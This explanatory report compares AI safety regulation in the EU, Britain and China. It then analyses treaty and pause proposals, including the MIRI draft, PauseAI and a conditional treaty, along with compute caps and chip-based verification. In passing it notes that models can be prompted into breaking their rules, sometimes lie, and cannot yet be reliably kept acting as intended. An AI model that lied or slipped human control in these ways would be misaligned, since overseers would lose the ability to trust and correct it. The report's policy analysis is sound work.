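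The 31 risks mainly concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights, and do not include loss of control. The same committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, does cover loss of control. It recommends ways to reduce that risk and to grade risks by severity, but it is guidance and does not require a proof or set a maximum probability of harm.

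China's rules may soon become broader. ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026) reports that on 3 November the national economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the 2023 measures largely miss. They could also extend the existing approach by adding more question banks and pass marks. These would be easy to inspect, but they would not show how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

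The table compares the instruments:

| Instrument | Status | What must be shown | Standard | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Managed risks, test results and acceptable remaining risk | Thresholds suited to the system's purpose; no common number | The provider for most listed uses, an independent assessor for some systems |
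| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Duties apply since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 | Evaluation, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No numerical limit on risk | The AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | A justification that systemic risks are acceptable | The company's own tiers, with an "appropriate" safety margin | The company, then the AI Office |
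| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard; published in 2023 | Robustness of a neural network | Formal proof of a stated property | Whoever chooses to rely on the standard |
| British government's AI bill | Promised in 2024; not introduced | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Holmes's private member's bill | Reintroduced in March 2025 | Thorough testing and access for auditors | No numerical limit on risk | A new AI Authority and accredited auditors |
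| China's generative AI measures and related standard | Measures in force since August 2023; standard since November 2025 | A security assessment and an algorithm filing | Pass marks such as 90% acceptable answers | The company, then the Cyberspace Administration |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance; revised in 2025 | Nothing compulsory | No numerical limit on risk | No formal judge |
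| China's life-cycle safety standards | Announced in November 2026 | To be decided | To be decided | To be decided |

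## Treaty and pause proposals that require safety to be shown first

Several campaign groups and researchers want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI until someone shows that it would be safe. A complete plan for such a halt would specify what stops, what triggers the stop, what evidence ends it, who judges that evidence, and how countries check that the others have stopped too. Most of the plans specify what should stop but are vague about what would allow development to resume, and none requires a formal proof before it does. No agreement between governments requires evidence of safety before development continues, though a group of AI companies made a voluntary promise of that kind in 2024.

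### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. If the labs would not agree quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain that the pause would not have stopped all other AI research or the use of systems already on the market. Almost 32,000 people have signed the letter, but no leading lab paused.

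The letter called for labs and independent experts to use the pause to write safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. But a footnote cites as precedent the OECD's AI principles, whose standard is only that systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". This is a weaker standard. The risk of driving a car can be reasonable even though some people will certainly die in one, but that doesn't make the car safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter also didn't name anyone to decide whether the protocols were good enough, or require the pause to last until they were.

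In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, with conditions for lifting the ban instead of a time limit. More than 134,000 people have signed it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay until scientists reach a "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and until it also has "strong public buy-in". The word "will" makes the first condition stricter than "can" would, because scientists would have to agree both that a safe method exists and that whoever builds the system will use it.

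In *The perpetual technological cage*, one signatory explains the second condition by arguing that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. Opinion polls could show whether the public supports going ahead, but governments would first have to agree whose public counts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, so this condition is far from met.

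### Treaties that would stop training

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. Countries would allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only "if their safety can be guaranteed". A new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would approve large training runs and releases. PauseAI does not define a guarantee. It wants the agency to test models but warns that tests alone are not enough, so a guarantee would need further evidence, which the proposal does not specify.

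The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require inspectors' approval for those above 10²². Some existing models exceed the higher limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

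The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or reduce the computing needed to train it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in about four years, and a limit on computing alone would no longer prevent its training.

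The restrictions are meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest what that might require:

- an alignment research field with "a years-long track record" of solving its problems
- "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence)
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
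- a globally monitored project that develops AI "with due caution"

The explanation of the plan leaves the details open, and world leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The draft treaty's clauses on duration and amendment contain no such test. The agreement has unlimited duration, and its Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, can amend it by consensus.

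*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, director of the British campaign group ControlAI, and three co-authors, describes measures intended to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first adopt domestic laws, then build international institutions to keep the restrictions stable, and then develop the science needed for powerful AI under human control. That science includes ways to measure intelligence and "safe-by-design AI engineering". The paper's summary gives no test for deciding when the science is good enough. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti also discusses monitoring training runs.

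An earlier draft by Miotti and Akash Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would set the limit at 10²¹ operations, a thousandth of MIRI's limit. A framework convention proposed by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others would prohibit systems with unacceptable risk "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". The word "adequate" gives whoever judges a system as much discretion as "safe" does.

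### A treaty that stops training only if something is wrong

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals, including PauseAI's and the draft by Miotti and Wasil, and proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would let development continue at first. National AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and examine models above it during training, with access to the models' internal workings. If an institute found a model's risk unacceptable, its country would have to pause that model's development.

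The institutes could also require a safety case that uses a range of evidence to "prove that risks are kept below quantified levels". This optional requirement is the only numerical condition among the main proposals. Scholefield and colleagues do not give the levels, although they cite the American nuclear benchmark of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

The treaty sets two different burdens of proof. One sentence requires the institutes to be "convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk". The next requires a pause if they "determine that a model poses unacceptable risk". A model with inconclusive evidence would fail the first test but would not trigger a pause under the second.

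On 29 November 2026 the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. An institute would probably have to stop frontier training now if it had to be convinced that training was safe, but it might let training continue if it had to show that it was dangerous.

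*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* explains why the treaty's supporters do not ask for an immediate pause. Many people find such a pause politically unacceptable because human-level AI may still be far away and AI can do a lot of good in the meantime. But a sudden breakthrough could bring the danger closer, so supporters want an agreement ready in advance.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

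In July 2026 six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, published a plan to slow the race to superintelligence. Larsen said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Kokotajlo argued that a delay would give society more time to prepare and solve the problems. A slower pace is easier to define than safety but is not evidence of it. If the main problems were still unsolved after ten years, a timetable alone would give no reason to keep waiting.

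The table lists the main proposals. The Future of Life Institute's tiers, which require a formal proof for artificial general intelligence, are stricter than any of them.

| Proposal | What stops | What ends the stop | Kind of condition | Who judges | How countries check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Training beyond GPT-4, immediately | At least six months, used to write protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Time, with demonstrated safety as the aim | Nobody named | The pause should be "verifiable"; no method given |
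| Superintelligence statement | Development of superintelligence, immediately | "Broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in" | Expert consensus and public support | Nobody named | Not specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | Development of superintelligence, immediately | 20 years, used to build a science of safe AI | Time | An international oversight system | Monitoring of training runs |
| MIRI draft | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | A track record and "an established consensus", among other suggestions | Demonstrated safety and expert consensus | The United States and China | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews and intelligence |
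| PauseAI | Training beyond GPT-4, immediately | Safety that "can be guaranteed" | Demonstrated safety | A new international agency | Chip tracking, energy monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers |
| Conditional treaty | A model above a computing threshold, if its risk is unacceptable | Institutes "convinced" that the risk is acceptable | Demonstrated safety, with an optional numerical limit | National AI safety institutes | Customs and financial records, remote monitoring and inspections |

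### Whether anyone could know that a condition had been met

Whoever judges whether superintelligence is safe would have to do so before it exists, using evidence from weaker systems. But Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They chose a limit on computing because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. This unpredictability is a good reason for a cautious limit, but it would also make it hard to certify later that a larger training run was safe.

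A track record provides limited assurance. By the 3/p rule, a research field that had solved 30 alignment problems in a row could claim with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 10%. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. The calculation also assumes that the next problem resembles the previous 30, which they doubt.

A formal proof would be easier to recognise, but a treaty that demanded one would still need expert consensus on the proof's specification and world model.

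Supporters of a halt can answer that people can tell developers have not met a safety standard even if the standard isn't defined exactly. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still prompt today's models into breaking their rules, and that models sometimes lie despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. This is a strong argument for starting a halt, but it gives little guidance on when to end one.

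Another objection is that AI could do the safety research itself, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems could solve the problem quickly, or that people could trust their help. AI's recent success in mathematics weakens the first doubt for problems whose answers a computer can check, but a computer can't yet check whether a more capable system will stay under human control.

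Researchers would also need to be able to produce evidence of safety during the halt. MIRI's draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, in some cases above the ordinary training limit. These would let some useful safety research continue, but interpreting them broadly could also restart the AI race.

### Whether a consensus rule lets a minority block progress

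"Broad" consensus presumably means less than unanimity, but the superintelligence statement does not specify how much agreement is needed or whose opinion counts. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms people at every task.

"Broad scientific consensus" could mean that 90% of experts put the risk below 1%, in which case just over a tenth of experts could keep the ban in force. It could also mean that two-thirds of experts put the risk below 10%, a threshold the 2023 respondents came within five percentage points of meeting. The Venice statement's test, an analysis that would convince the scientific community, also doesn't specify how many experts must agree or how low they must put the risk.

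The choice of experts would be just as disputed. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for companies that would profit from lifting a ban, while many specialists in AI risk joined the field because they were already worried. An assessment like the International AI Safety Report could describe the disagreement fairly, but its writers do not vote, and a treaty would need a way to turn their description into a decision.

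Any rule about whether to proceed favors one side when experts disagree. At present, companies continue in that situation, and under the statement they would have to wait. Supporters can defend waiting on the grounds that an unnecessary delay does a lot of harm but can be ended later, while extinction can't be reversed.

MIRI's draft gives the United States and China each a veto over lifting the restrictions. Either government could keep them in force even if every scientist wanted to lift them, perhaps because it had fallen behind or wanted a concession on trade. The two governments could also agree to lift the restrictions without consulting any scientist. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could tighten the computing limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

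### Whether an impossible condition is a permanent ban

A ban that lasts until someone shows that superintelligence is safe will never end if nobody can show it. PauseAI openly accepts this, saying that AI alignment may have no solution and that in that case "we should never allow training of such systems". Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by a MIRI researcher, contrasts this with plans in which American companies race ahead of China and then have only a couple of months to solve every safety problem.

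The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared the debate about existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". If the comparison is right, people cannot learn how to make superintelligence safe until they have something close to it, and a ban would prevent the research needed to lift it. One reply is that jet engines failed one at a time, so engineers survived to study the failures. MIRI's researchers think the first serious failure of a superintelligence could leave no one alive to study it. Which side is right depends on how much people can learn about stronger systems from weaker ones, which is still unknown.

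A ban with no realistic end also has drawbacks that a temporary one does not. Scher and colleagues concede that under their agreement people would forgo useful AI, America would give up its lead and industry would suffer losses. They hope existing models and narrow tools would provide many of the same benefits.

In practice, the halt might end for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues expect that world leaders may one day have to compare the risk of a secret project building superintelligence with the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. The draft requires a review conference every three years, which would at least make governments discuss the halt regularly. A government that thinks the lifting condition is impossible to meet should still say so before signing, because its citizens might support a ten-year pause but oppose a permanent ban.

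### Guarantees that a country is keeping its word

A treaty needs another kind of guarantee, about governments rather than AI systems. China and the United States would each want to know that the other was not secretly training a model above the limit. Verifying this would require inspectors to find the chips and learn what people are using them for, but it would not require anyone to solve the alignment problem.

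MIRI's draft would require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 of these chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an unmonitored cluster is too slow for most of the training that the draft bans. But they would reach 10²², the level at which a developer needs approval, in about a week, and 10²³, the limit on further training of an existing model, in 73 days. Even at half speed, an owner who ignored the rules could pass both lower limits within five months.

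At first, inspectors would work in the data centres. The coalition would also develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections. Nora Ammann, David Dalrymple and two other researchers have proposed a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip in a protective enclosure with a small second processor.
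2. The second processor examines the work that the owner gives the chip and blocks anything that breaks the agreed rules.
3. If someone opens the enclosure, the device disables itself.
4. Governments can change the rules later, but only with an update that all the required parties have signed. This is the "flexible" part.

For example, the chips could count the operations in a training run and stop it at 10²⁴ unless both the US and Chinese governments had signed a permit. They could also issue a signed statement that a run had stayed under the limit, without revealing the model or its data. Each government could check the statement for itself.

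Formal verification is better suited to enforcing a compute limit than to a large language model, because "stop after 10²⁴ operations" is an exact specification and the program that enforces it could be small. But a proof that the program works would not show that a model trained with fewer operations is safe.

The design also depends on the hardware. A manufacturer might hide a flaw in the second processor, or a government might find a way into the enclosure. Chips already in use lack the mechanism, and Scher and colleagues warn that the owner of chips that nobody has located could refuse to update them. Scholefield and colleagues rank hardware methods as the least feasible of four kinds of verification, behind inspections, remote sensing, and customs and financial intelligence.

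Banned research is harder to detect than banned training. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for American and Chinese officials to interview many of them. The draft also offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. But Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on a different approach to AI.

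The draft lets countries request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host must give access within 24 hours. However, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. Each country's intelligence agencies would still monitor the other country independently, which reduces the problem but relies on evidence that they may not want to share.

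As a last resort, the draft permits countries to sabotage or bomb facilities that are building superintelligence. False evidence of cheating could therefore start a war, so reliable verification matters almost as much as the limit itself. The draft also requires a country that leaves the agreement to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues mention stronger deterrents, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

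### What governments have agreed

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Their declaration gives developers a strong responsibility for safety, including by testing their systems, but it does not prevent them from training or releasing a model that has failed a test.

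The companies' promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024 went further. Sixteen AI companies, later joined by others, agreed to define thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. This makes development depend on safety, but the promise is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them. Four leading companies have since weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. Governments in Seoul agreed only to work together on identifying thresholds for severe risk.

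The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024 and legally binds the countries that ratify it. Scholefield and colleagues call it the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires countries to assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI. It does not require evidence of safety before development. It also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, so it would cover little of the training that the pause proposals aim to stop.

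On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Burnham warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", as CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

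- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

None of these requires developers to delay development. The announcement does not say that a developer must stop if independent experts find it is managing its risks badly. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those standards could add such a rule.

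If governments required the first guardrail to be met before training, they would have to halt the training of more capable models until researchers found a way to meet it. The institute's letter to Burnham, written the day before the announcement, says that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Burnham has not proposed such a halt.
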